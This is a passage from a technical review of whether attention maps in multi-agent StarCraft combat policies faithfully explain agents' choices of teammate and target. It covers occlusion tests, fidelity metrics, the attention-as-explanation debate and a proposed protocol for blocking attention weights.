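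A large divergence can come from changes in actions other than the one we want to explain. Suppose an agent attacks with probability 0.5, moves north with probability 0.4 and moves south with probability 0.1. If blanking a teammate swaps the probabilities of moving north and south, the divergence is 0.42, twice that of the first example, but the probability of attacking stays at 0.5. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which studies agents that play chess, Go and Atari games, reports that such tests often highlight inputs irrelevant to the action taken. Its method scores an input by its effect on that action and lowers the score if the input mainly affects other actions.

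Blanking one unit at a time can also miss information that two units share. If two teammates are both firing at enemy 1, seeing either of them may be enough to make the agent choose another enemy. Only blanking both would then change the policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses Shapley values, which average each input's effect over the possible combinations of other inputs. If blanking both teammates gave a divergence of 0.21, each would get half the credit, or 0.105.

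### Five networks in SMACv2

Hong applied occlusion to an attention policy in a SMACv2 scenario with three allied Terran units. The Marine has the role label "Strike", the Marauder "Vanguard" and the Medivac "Support". SMACv2 doesn't supply such labels, so Hong added three role-encoding numbers to the agent's own token and to each teammate's token. The labels therefore affect both the query and the keys, and the network can learn, for example, that a Marine should attend to a Medivac.

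Hong trained five versions of the network, each with five random seeds. A seed sets the random starting values and choices of one training run. The flat networks in the table process the whole observation as one list, without attention. The ± figures are standard deviations across each version's five runs.

| Version | Role labels | Policies | Battles won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention network | Yes | One per role | 79.4 ± 3.3 |
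| Without the exchange of information among teammates' tokens | Yes | One per role | 65.6 ± 10.4 |
| Full attention network, unlabelled | No | One shared by all | 65.4 ± 8.7 |
| Flat network | Yes | One per role | 48.0 ± 15.5 |
| Flat network, unlabelled | No | One per role | 46.4 ± 4.9 |

The full attention network's win rate was 31.4 percentage points higher than the labelled flat network's. Part of this gap may come from empty teammate slots, which the attention network masks but the flat network has to process. When Hong filled those slots with random noise instead of zeros, the flat network's win rate rose by up to 10.7 points, about a third of the gap.

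The attention network did 14.0 points worse without the labels, but that version also used one shared policy instead of three. Hong therefore treats 14.0 points as the most the labels could have contributed. In the flat networks, where only the labels changed, the difference was 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

### The role-routing matrix

Hong summarizes attention to teammates in a role-routing matrix. Each entry is the average weight that an agent in one role gives to a teammate in another. No agent has a teammate in its own role, so the diagonal is empty.

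| Agent | Weight on the Marine | Weight on the Marauder | Weight on the Medivac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine | – | 0.473 ± 0.072 | 0.527 ± 0.072 |
| Marauder | 0.565 ± 0.203 | – | 0.435 ± 0.203 |
| Medivac | 0.633 ± 0.200 | 0.367 ± 0.200 | – |

Before looking at the results, Hong predicted that the Marine would attend mainly to the Medivac, which heals others. The Marine's average attention to the Medivac is higher than the 0.5 that even attention would give each teammate, but only by 0.027, which is less than the standard error of about 0.03. The largest preference in the matrix is the Medivac's for the Marine, at 0.133 above even attention, but its standard error is about 0.09. The standard deviations are large enough that individual runs must have had stronger preferences than these averages, but the favoured teammate varied between runs.

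The matrix also raises a problem with one of Hong's main claims, that attention is 4.5 times as concentrated as a comparable measure for the flat network. This is the ratio of two standard deviations, 0.246 for attention and 0.055 for the flat network. On a conference poster, Hong defines concentration as the standard deviation of the off-diagonal cells, but the six cells above give 0.087. Counting the three empty diagonal cells as zeros gives the published 0.246, but perfectly even attention would then score 0.236, so the attention in this matrix is, on average, only slightly uneven. Hong reports that two other measures of concentration rank the networks in the same order, but doesn't give their values.

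### A correlation of 0.976, or 0.655

For the occlusion test, Hong set each teammate's token to zero but kept its mask at 1, so the attention layer still treated the teammate as present. The correlation between the raw KL divergences and the attention weights was 0.655, and it rose to 0.976 when Hong rescaled each row of divergences to sum to 1.

Rescaling removes the differences in how much each agent depends on its teammates overall. The invented results below show how much this can matter.

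| Agent | Attention to its two teammates | KL divergence when each is blanked | The same, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.009, 0.011 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| B | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.060, 0.040 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| C | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.026, 0.014 | 0.65, 0.35 |

The rescaled divergences match the attention weights exactly, for a correlation of 1, while the raw divergences correlate with them at only 0.33. Agent A gives one teammate a weight of 0.55, but blanking that teammate hardly changes its policy. Agent B's policy changes almost four times as much when a teammate with a weight of only 0.40 is blanked. Agent A's attention weights don't show that it barely uses its teammates.

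The lower correlation, 0.655, is therefore the relevant one for comparing cells across agents. It means that attention accounts for about 43 per cent of the variation in the raw divergences. The higher correlation measures only whether an agent's attention favours the teammate it depends on more.

That question is also easier to answer correctly with only two teammates. If the first has a weight of 0.6, the second must have 0.4, so each row has only one free number. The same applies to the rescaled divergences. If Hong calculated the correlation from one average row per role, the six cells contain only three independent numbers. Even so, three random numbers would match this closely only about once in 80 tries, so some relation between attention and occlusion would be likely.

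The result would be much weaker evidence if the calculation included the diagonal zeros, as the concentration figure apparently did. An occlusion table with 0.5 in every off-diagonal cell would then have a correlation of 0.96 with Hong's attention matrix. Even a table in which every preference was reversed would reach 0.83. Hong doesn't specify which cells the correlation covers, or whether it uses averages or individual steps. If it uses averages, it can't show whether the map picks out the right teammate at a particular moment in a battle.

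Larger battles would be a better test. With nine units on each side, an agent has eight teammates, so each row has seven free numbers. Hong trained policies for battles of this size but gives the correlation only for three against three. The large-battle policies were also weak, winning 11 per cent of battles when trained from scratch. For the attention policy, Hong puts the largest divergence in a row at about 0.08, compared with about 5.6 for the flat network. A divergence of 5.6 is extreme, because an agent that had been certain of an action would take it less than 0.4 per cent of the time after the teammate was removed.

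Hong calls the occlusion measure heuristic and, even with these results, does not present the attention weights as causal explanations.

### When two more training runs reversed a result

After three training runs, Hong's results suggested that the Marine attended mainly to the Marauder, contrary to the prediction. After five, the average favoured the Medivac, as did four of the five runs. If the first three runs were among those five, at least two of them favoured the Medivac, and one run that strongly favoured the Marauder must have outweighed them.

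Hong concludes that three runs are too few for claims like this. Five may also be too few. If each run were equally likely to favour either teammate, at least four of five would favour the Medivac about 19 per cent of the time. Four of five runs also favoured the Medivac in the nine-against-nine battles, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The teammate that received the most attention weight also depended on the network's design. In the same battle with the same unit types, but without the exchange of information among teammates' tokens, the Marine gave the Marauder an average weight of 0.751 and the Medivac 0.249. One possible reason is that, with the exchange, the Marine can learn about the Marauder by attending to the Medivac. Occlusion accounts for this indirect route because blanking the Marauder also changes the Medivac's token.

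Published attention maps from combat often come from a single trained policy. Hong's results suggest that a second policy, trained the same way on the same battle, could attend most to a different unit.

### Testing maps of communication between agents

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested attention weights on a larger set of tasks. Their agents send information to one another through a graph attention network, in which each agent gathers messages from the whole team, including itself, and weighs them by attention. The team has to complete one of three tasks in a simulator:

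- In blind navigation, each agent has to reach its own goal without colliding with the others, whose positions it cannot observe.
- In blind passage, the team has to go through a narrow gap in a wall and form up on the other side.
- In blind discovery, at least two agents have to meet at a hidden landmark.

Kailas and colleagues used teams of three, four and five and ran each test 50 times. They compared three ways of explaining a policy, each of which assigns a weight from 0 to 1 to every link between agents. Attention Explainer uses the attention weights. GNNExplainer searches for link weights that preserve as much information as possible about the network's output. GraphMask keeps or removes each link entirely, keeping as few as possible.

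To evaluate an explanation, they ran the policy with the links weighted as the explanation specified, and then with the complement, in which a link weighted 0.8 gets 0.2 and so on. They used four measures:

| Measure | How they calculated it | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive fidelity | Change in the output when the policy uses only the complement | Higher |
| Negative fidelity | Change in the output when the policy uses only the explanation | Lower |
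| Delta fidelity | Positive fidelity minus negative fidelity | Higher |
| Unfaithfulness | 1 − exp(−KL), comparing the original output with the output under the explanation | Lower |

Positive fidelity tests whether the highlighted links are necessary, and negative fidelity tests whether they are sufficient. Unfaithfulness rescales the KL divergence to between 0 and 1, so the 0.21 in the first example would become 0.19.

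With ordinary training, GNNExplainer had the best delta fidelity, followed by the attention weights and then GraphMask. On unfaithfulness, the attention weights were marginally better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and worse in the other four. The weights therefore contained some information about which messages mattered, but GNNExplainer, which is designed to find those messages, did better on one measure and about as well on the other.

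### Training agents to have sharper maps

Kailas and colleagues then trained new policies with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights:

*H* = −Σ α ln α

Entropy is highest when attention is even and zero when one agent receives all of it. With three agents, even attention has an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. The training loss included this entropy multiplied by 10 in navigation and by 50 in the other two tasks.

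After this training, the attention weights beat GNNExplainer on both delta fidelity and unfaithfulness. The penalty had mixed effects on GNNExplainer's own scores. Task performance changed little overall:

| Task and team size | Success without penalty (%) | Success with penalty (%) | Average steps without penalty | Average steps with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 | 99 | 99 | 48 | 49 |
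| Navigation, 4 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 64 |
| Navigation, 5 | 80 | 90 | 201 | 176 |
| Passage, 3 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 49 |
| Passage, 4 | 69 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Passage, 5 | 91 | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Discovery, 3 | 92 | 87 | 112 | 145 |
| Discovery, 4 | 99 | 95 | 95 | 135 |
| Discovery, 5 | 92 | 95 | 113 | 109 |

In navigation and passage, success means the share of agents that reached their goals, and in discovery it means the share of runs in which the team found the landmark. In passage with four agents, success rose from 69 to 100 per cent, but average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1 and the share of runs without collisions between agents fell from 58 to 32 per cent. The number of steps varied so much between runs that the apparent slowdown in discovery may be partly due to chance.

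These results show that researchers can train agents whose attention maps are easier to interpret, with little loss of performance. But the penalty also changes the policy by encouraging agents to rely on fewer messages, which makes a map with a few bright cells more likely to be accurate. We can't conclude that a similar map from UPDeT or STAIRS-Former, which were trained without this penalty, is equally reliable.

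The attention weights also lost their clear lead over GNNExplainer when Kailas and colleagues tested navigation policies on larger teams than those used in training, for example six agents instead of three. As the teams grew, GNNExplainer sometimes matched or beat the attention weights. The researchers suggest that the penalty affected attention less in team sizes the policy had never seen.

### Why the fidelity scores favour sharp attention

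Part of the improvement may come from how the fidelity measures work. With three agents and even attention, each link has a weight of 1/3 in the explanation and 2/3 in the complement. The complement keeps twice as much of the graph, so the explanation looks insufficient and unnecessary even if the agent used all three messages equally.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose all messages are identical, the output is just their weighted sum, and the explanation multiplies each message by its link weight. The original weights sum to 1, so the original output has size 1. The explanation multiplies each attention weight by itself, which gives an output of Σα², and the complement gives 1 − Σα². Then

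delta fidelity = Σα² − (1 − Σα²) = 2Σα² − 1

| Attention weights | Positive fidelity | Negative fidelity | Delta fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In all three rows, the weights match exactly how much the agent took from each message, yet the scores range from −0.33 to 1. Unfaithfulness would also favour sharp attention, because the output under the explanation moves closer to the original as Σα² rises. Real messages differ and pass through further layers, so the scores in Kailas and colleagues' experiments also reflect other things. But if these scores increase after training for sharper attention, part of the increase comes from how the measures are defined.

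Kailas and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the penalty, based on the distance between an explanation and its complement:

*D* = Σ |2α − 1|

They prove that even attention gives the smallest possible distance and that putting all the weight on one agent gives a larger one. They then conclude that lowering the entropy increases the distance, but this isn't always true. For a row of three weights, even weights give *D* = 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, although the entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.69. The distance rises only once some weight exceeds one half. A larger distance also shows only that the explanation and its complement differ more, not that the explanation is more accurate.

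### Blanked inputs the network has never seen

Occlusion can change a network's output sharply just because the network never saw anything like the blanked input in training, so the change may not show how the network used the original input. In Kailas and colleagues' tasks, every agent could always communicate with every other, so the policies were never trained with weakened or missing links.

Hong's blanked teammates also differ from real ones. They have no role label, which a real teammate always has, yet the mask still marks them as present. If the features encode health and relative position in the usual way, a blanked teammate appears to have no health and to stand exactly where the agent is. Some of the measured divergence may come from this odd combination.

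Hong's experiment with empty slots shows that the values used to fill them can affect the policy. Replacing the zeros in the flat network's empty slots with the average features of real teammates produced a KL divergence of 0.096, although no teammate had appeared or disappeared. The flat network's win rate ranged from 40.7 to 56.7 per cent across the different fillings. The attention network was almost unaffected because it masks these slots, but the filling could still affect it in the occlusion test, where the mask is off.

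Zeros are a more usual input for a network that processes SMAC observations without such a mask, because SMAC also uses them for dead and unseen units. With zeros, the test measures how the agent would act if the teammate were gone, which may differ from how it would act if it ignored a teammate that was still present. The agent's history token may still contain information about the teammate from a moment earlier.

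One safeguard is to repeat the test with different replacements for the removed teammate's features, such as zeros, average features and the features of a unit from another battle, and check whether the ranking of teammates stays the same. Researchers can also keep the inputs and replace only the attention weights, or stage a real change in the battle. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes work on interpreting multi-agent policies as still "anecdotal" and argues that the field needs more robust tests of explanations, including tests on unfamiliar inputs.

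### The missing test on enemies

Both studies measured attention only to teammates. Hong's network calculates attention to enemies separately, but the analysis doesn't cover that calculation, and Kailas and colleagues' tasks have no enemies. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a bright enemy cell marks the enemy an agent is acting on.

No published study appears to have blanked individual enemies in the input to a SMAC attention policy and compared the effects with their attention weights. The closest study is *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which trains agents to summarize their observations as a set of learned concepts, some of which correspond to individual enemies. On 3s_vs_5z, a battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, it forced one concept at a time to be present or absent and found that the concepts affected the policy to different degrees. But changing a concept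 is not the same as blanking an enemy's token, and the test ran only 10 battles per setting. A policy with a true win rate of 90 per cent would win all 10 about a third of the time, so small effects would be hard to detect.

Other studies blank enemies or measure their influence, but they explain something other than an agent's choice of target. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes it achieves and of its predictions. In the study that introduced SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues examined predictions. They hid different features and trained new networks to reproduce the team Q-values of a trained QMIX policy. In battles between five random Terran units on each side, the typical error as a share of the average Q-value was:

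| Hidden features | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Enemies' positions | 10.0 |
| Enemies' health | 11.8 |
| All features of teammates | 14.5 |
| All features of enemies | 15.1 |
| All of these features | 24.3 |

Enemy health was the most important single feature in all the SMACv2 scenarios tested. This shows that enemy health helps predict the team's future reward, but not that an agent uses it to choose between enemies. The new networks could also learn to infer hidden features from the remaining ones, while an agent in an occlusion test has to act without retraining.

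Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, studied how agents affect the team's reward. They replaced some agents' actions with random ones and trained a second set of policies to find the agents whose random actions would reduce the reward least. The remaining agents count as important. The method identifies which of a team's own members matter to its success, but not which unit any of them is responding to.

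Two studies of other games connect opponents to an agent's actions. In simulated football, *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much the ball carrier's action probabilities shift in response to opponents and to teammates. It treats all the opponents as one group, so it can't identify the one that mattered most. In one-on-one combat, *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) applied two attribution methods to the same policy. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, gave most of the credit to the states of the player and the enemy. A gradient-based method ranked inputs that set the agent's style of play among the most influential. Because there was only one enemy, neither method could show how an agent chooses between several. Their disagreement also suggests that a researcher should not rely on a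 single method to check an attention map.

An occlusion test on enemies would also need more care than one on teammates, because each enemy has its own attack action. Suppose an agent attacks enemy 1 with probability 0.3, attacks enemy 2 with probability 0.5 and retreats with probability 0.2. If the researcher removes enemy 2 from both the observation and the mask of legal actions, the probabilities might become 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The KL divergence is infinite because an action that had a probability of 0.5 is no longer possible. But the agent still prefers attacking enemy 1 to retreating by three to two, so enemy 2 mattered only as a possible target.

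Keeping the original mask avoids the infinite value but leaves another problem in networks with action binding. Blanking enemy 2 removes the features that reach the score for attacking it through the residual connection, so that score can change even if no token gives enemy 2 any attention. A researcher should therefore report the effect on attacking the blanked enemy separately from the effect on the choice among the other actions. If blanking enemies with large attention weights changed the choice among the other actions more, the weights would contain information about the agent's decision that its attack action does not.

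## Overriding the attention weights

Blanking an enemy removes its features from the whole network, so this can't show whether they influenced the action through attention or through the direct route. Researchers can separate these routes by keeping the observation fixed and changing only the attention weights. If the agent still attacks the same enemy, that choice did not depend on the original weights.

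### Uniform, shuffled and blocked weights

A researcher can make all the weights in a row equal, shuffle them among the tokens, or block one token. To block a token, the researcher sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again. Here are all three changes applied to the invented row from the first section:

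| Token gathered from | Original | Uniform | One possible shuffle | Enemy 1 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own unit | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Enemy 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| History | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Replacing the attention weights with uniform ones tests whether the policy depends on weighting tokens differently. Shuffling the weights among tokens keeps them as concentrated as before and tests whether it matters which tokens get the large weights. Neither test reveals much about a policy like HiSSD, whose weights are already nearly uniform.

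All three changes leave enemy 1's features at its own token, and a residual connection can still carry them to the score for attacking that enemy. Blanking enemy 1 would remove those features, but it would also change the token's query and key, and therefore many of the attention weights.

The effect of blocking depends on more than the size of the weight. If a row's output is *o*, and the blocked token has weight α and value vector *v*, then the output changes by

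α / (1 − α) × (*o* − *v*)

Blocking a token with a weight of 0.40 changes the output by two thirds of the difference between *o* and *v*. If *v* is close to *o*, blocking the token barely changes the output, because the remaining tokens supply nearly the same information. If *v* is close to zero, as in one kind of attention sink, the output keeps its direction but grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α). Blocking a sink like this that has a weight of 0.9 makes the output ten times as long, although the sink supplied no information.

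### The dispute over text classifiers

The best-known tests of this kind come from a 2019 dispute about language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results are for networks with a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions and so mixes information from other words into each word's vector. An attention layer then gives each vector a weight, and the network predicts from their weighted sum.

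After training, "Attention is not Explanation" kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For one negative film review, the median change was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the attention map suggested that the word "waste" was largely responsible for the verdict.

Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. For the film review, they found weights that favoured "was" over "waste" and gave the same prediction. They found very different weights for many other texts too. Detecting diabetes from hospital records was an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights changed its output considerably, probably because a few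 words in the record revealed the diagnosis.

This result has a direct counterpart in combat. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action will attack the same enemy as long as that attack scores highest, so its scores can change much more than Jain and Wallace's limits allowed without changing its action. Action binding also makes rival maps easy to construct. In the simplified one-layer network, the choice between two enemies depends only on the differences between their rows. A researcher could therefore move 0.5 of the weight from the history token to enemy 3 in every attack row, which would brighten enemy 3's column without changing the agent's ranking of the enemies. The move could change only the comparison between attacking and moving.

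Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the more modest claim that large weights mark the most important inputs to the attention layer. They trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and predict review ratings, choosing among five or ten possible answers. They then set one weight to zero and rescaled the rest, which is equivalent to blocking that input before the softmax. Removing the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were close. In one type of network, where attention typically covered ten or fewer sentences, neither removal changed the chosen answer for 84 to 90 per cent of texts.

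They also removed weights one after another, largest first, until the answer changed. They repeated this with the weights ordered by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the network's confidence in its answer. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order changed the answer sooner for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

A gradient may help because it includes the effect of a token's value on the score, which the attention map leaves out. In the simplified combat network, this effect is *u*·*v*ₖ, the gradient of an attack score with respect to the weight on token *k*. Serrano and Smith also tried multiplying each gradient by its weight, which in the combat network gives the token's contribution to the score. Overriding weights in order of this product usually changed the answer slightly sooner than using the gradient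 alone.

Attention did better in Serrano and Smith's networks without an encoder, where its ranking was about as good as the gradient's or better. Jain and Wallace found a similar pattern when they compared attention with gradients for the input words. The average rank correlation was 0.08 to 0.47 with a recurrent encoder and 0.48 to 0.84 with an encoder that processed each word separately. These results favour using attention maps from a policy's first attention layer, where each column still represents one unit's features. But Serrano and Smith did not test self-attention or multiple heads, both of which combat transformers use.

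Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. A search that treats every weight as a free number can find different rival weights for each text, but perhaps no single trained network could produce all of them. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that their rival weights might be unlikely under the trained attention layer.

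Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete rival networks to make the same predictions with different attention. They also imposed the original and rival weights on a simpler network that processed each word separately, and the rival weights gave worse results. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words mattered. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of training produced different attention in classification but not in question answering or sentence inference. How easily a network can learn rival weights therefore depends on the task.

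For a SMAC policy, the equivalent would be to train a copy to reduce

difference in actions − λ × difference in attention

over observations from many battles, where λ sets how strongly training pushes the two maps apart. If the copy chose the same targets while attending to other units, the original map would be only one of several that could accompany the same behaviour. If no such copy emerged, the map would be more closely tied to the policy, although the training might simply have failed to find one.

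The objection matters less for a claim about one decision. If an agent chooses to attack enemy 2 under its own weights and under each of 100 shuffled sets, that choice did not depend on how the weights were distributed across units, even if no network could learn the shuffled ones. The objection matters more when the action changes, because the rest of the network may be reacting to weights unlike any in its training.

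### Uniform attention on unfamiliar inputs

Newer experiments apply these methods to transformers, though none of those described here tests a combat agent. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could classify the training data correctly either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which pass the first check but fail the second.

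Making every attention weight uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. On unfamiliar strings, the same change sometimes raised accuracy a lot and sometimes lowered it a lot. The effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup calculations that work on familiar inputs and fail on others.

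If combat policies behave similarly, uniform weights could barely change an agent's actions in SMAC's standard battles but still change them noticeably in a battle with unusual positions or health values. A researcher who tested only the standard battles might wrongly conclude that the policy did not use attention.

The experiment also shows that attention can predict a behaviour without causing it. Some attention heads tracked whether the brackets broke the nesting rule, and networks with such heads usually followed that rule on unfamiliar strings. But making attention uniform in one common type of these heads improved the networks' use of the rule, so the heads' attention had been interfering with the behaviour it predicted. A high attention weight on an enemy could likewise predict an agent's target across many battles without helping the agent choose it.

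### Changing the value and keeping the weight

When blocking a token changes the output, either the token carried important information or it served as a sink for spare attention weight. To distinguish these explanations in vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues not only blocked tokens but also replaced their value vectors while keeping the attention weights fixed. For sinks with a value near zero, substituting the value of a sink from another image changed little, while substituting an ordinary token's value was much more disruptive. The network therefore needed a near-zero value at that position, rather than that sink's particular value.

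When a sink broadcast a vector to many tokens, setting its value to zero substantially changed the network's description of the image. Replacing the value with a sink value from another image again did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary value. These sinks therefore supplied something the network used, but most of it was the same from image to image.

The same replacement would be useful in combat. Suppose blocking enemy 3 changes an agent's target. The researcher could restore the original weights and give enemy 3's token its average value vector from other battles. If the agent returned to its original target, its choice probably didn't depend on the details of enemy 3's current health and position.

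### Blocking attention in robot policies

Robot policies are closer to combat agents because they choose actions repeatedly and each action affects what they observe next. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5 and OpenVLA, two models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. While the models produced actions, the study blocked attention from the action tokens to all the image tokens or all the text tokens. The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks completed in four groups, with 200 attempts per group.

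| Model and blocked tokens | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

While producing actions, π0.5 depends heavily on attention to the images, and OpenVLA depends on both images and text. π0.5 may still use its instructions, because its image and text tokens exchange information before it starts to produce actions. The image tokens may therefore already contain what the model needs from the text.

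Shi and colleagues also blocked tokens that they expected to matter little. Blocking OpenVLA's attention to a newline token lowered its score by only 0.4 percentage points, so the large failures were not a general reaction to blocking. Blocking only the instruction tokens lowered π0.5's score by 1.3 points, while blocking all the text, which also includes a start token and a newline token, lowered it by an average of 13.8 points across the four groups. If the 1.3 points are also an average over the four groups, most of the drop came from blocking the start and newline tokens, which contain no instruction. That would fit an attention sink.

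The effects of separate blocks are not additive. When Shi and colleagues blocked the earlier exchange between images and text, π0.5's success on LIBERO-10 fell to zero. When they also blocked the model's attention to text while it produced actions, success rose to 71.5 per cent. One block can evidently leave the model with misleading information that a second block removes. Shi and colleagues say their method tests whether a pathway is necessary under a particular intervention, and they leave tests of sufficiency to later work.

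### The same map with different behaviour

*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed a robot policy's internal vectors without editing its attention weights, then checked whether the attention map showed the change. The method replaces what each layer in the last third of the network adds to the action tokens with a running average that includes earlier layers' contributions.

Covering the relevant object in the image changes the policy's internal state, and the relative size of that change measures how much the state depends on the object. In π0.5, the relative change rose from 0.056 to 0.087 with the new method. The attention maps looked similar before and after the method was applied, and the share of attention on the object stayed close to its original level in every layer.

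Average success across five groups of tasks also rose, but only from 48.2 to 50.1 per cent, and success fell slightly in three of the groups. In the group with altered goals or target objects, it rose from 6.8 to 18.8 per cent, with 500 attempts under the new method, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Two policies can therefore have nearly the same attention map but differ in how much they depend on an object and how often they succeed.

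### Evidence that attention can track effects

The most favourable recent result comes from Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, who studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They gave the model the correct answer and recorded which parts of the image it attended to. They then ranked the tokens in the model's written reasoning by their attention to those parts, and blocked later tokens from attending to roughly the top 15 per cent. They measured how much this lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer.

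Blocking the high-ranked tokens did more damage than blocking the same number of other tokens. Across 1,429 responses to 200 questions, the average difference was 0.96 standard deviations against the lowest-ranked tokens, 1.01 against random tokens, and 0.85 against tokens at similar positions in the response. If the differences were normally distributed, 0.85 would mean that blocking the high-ranked tokens had the larger effect in about 80 per cent of comparisons.

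Attention rank therefore helped predict the effect of an intervention. But the ranking used how much each token attended to the image, not how much attention it received. The equivalent in a SMAC policy would be to block attention to the tokens whose rows have the largest weights on enemy 2. The result supports reading rows as signs of which tokens carry useful information, but it doesn't test whether the unit whose column has the largest weights is the one that matters. Zheng and colleagues describe attention as a proxy, not a causal explanation.

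### Testing a SMAC policy

None of the experiments described above on UPDeT, ATM, HiSSD or STAIRS-Former overrides a trained policy's attention weights. Among the multi-agent studies, Kailas and colleagues came closest by strengthening and weakening the links between teammates, but their tasks had no enemies.

A researcher would start with the decisions used in a count of matches, those where the agent attacked with at least two legal targets. For each one, they would keep the observation, the history token and the mask of legal actions fixed, and block one enemy's column in every row, in all heads and layers. The agent might then attack the same enemy, attack another, move or stop. The researcher would then restore the weights and repeat the test, blocking the column only in the attack rows, which belong to the enemy tokens. In 3m, with three living enemies, testing each enemy both ways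 takes six extra runs of the network per decision.

In a one-layer network with action binding, the two tests together narrow down how the enemy affected the decision:

| Column blocked in every row | Column blocked in the attack rows only | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Another target | Another target | Information gathered from this enemy helped the agent choose between targets |
| Moves or stops | Moves or stops | Attention to this enemy made attacking score higher relative to moving or stopping |
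| Moves or stops | Same target | The enemy affected the decision to shoot through the agent's own row |
| Same target | Moves or stops | The enemy affected all the scores in a similar way |
| Same target | Same target | The choice did not depend on attention to this enemy at this step |

The fourth result is easy to misread. Suppose attacking enemy 2 scores 7, retreating scores 5 and attacking enemy 1 scores 4. Enemy 3 is almost dead, a sign that the battle is nearly won, and this adds 3 points to every score. If blocking enemy 3 in every row removes those points, the scores become 4, 2 and 1, and the agent still attacks enemy 2. If the researcher blocks enemy 3 only in the attack rows, retreating still scores 5 but attacking enemy 2 falls to 4, so the agent retreats. The second test alone would suggest that enemy 3 was the reason for attacking, even though it did not affect the choice. The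 researcher should therefore also record the order of the attack scores, which stays the same throughout this example.

In a one-layer network, both tests give the same attack scores, so the policy cannot switch to another target in the first test and show no change in the second. In UPDeT, which has two layers, that result would suggest an indirect path through another unit's token.

If nothing changes in either test, the agent may still be relying on the enemy's health and distance through the direct route. Another token may also supply the same information, or the history token may hold it from an earlier step. Blanking the enemy's features as well would help distinguish these possibilities. If that changes the agent's target but blocking the enemy's column does not, the direct route is the most likely explanation.

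Blocking attention to an enemy in every row also blocks the cell where the enemy's token attends to itself. Without a residual connection, this cell may be the main way the enemy's features reach the score for attacking it, so blocking it is similar to blanking the enemy. It isn't clear whether UPDeT has that connection, so a researcher should run the test both with and without blocking this cell.

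The test also needs to block a dead unit with a similar weight for comparison. If that changes the policy's target just as often, the changes probably come from redistributing the weight and not from losing information about the living enemy. Blocking an enemy within range that has a lower weight would show whether the higher-weighted enemy has more influence.

The usual reading of an attention map is that the brightest enemy is the target. To support that reading, blocking attention to that enemy would have to lower the score for attacking it relative to the other enemies, across many decisions. Even a large influence on the policy's output would not be enough by itself.

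## Changing the battle and watching the target

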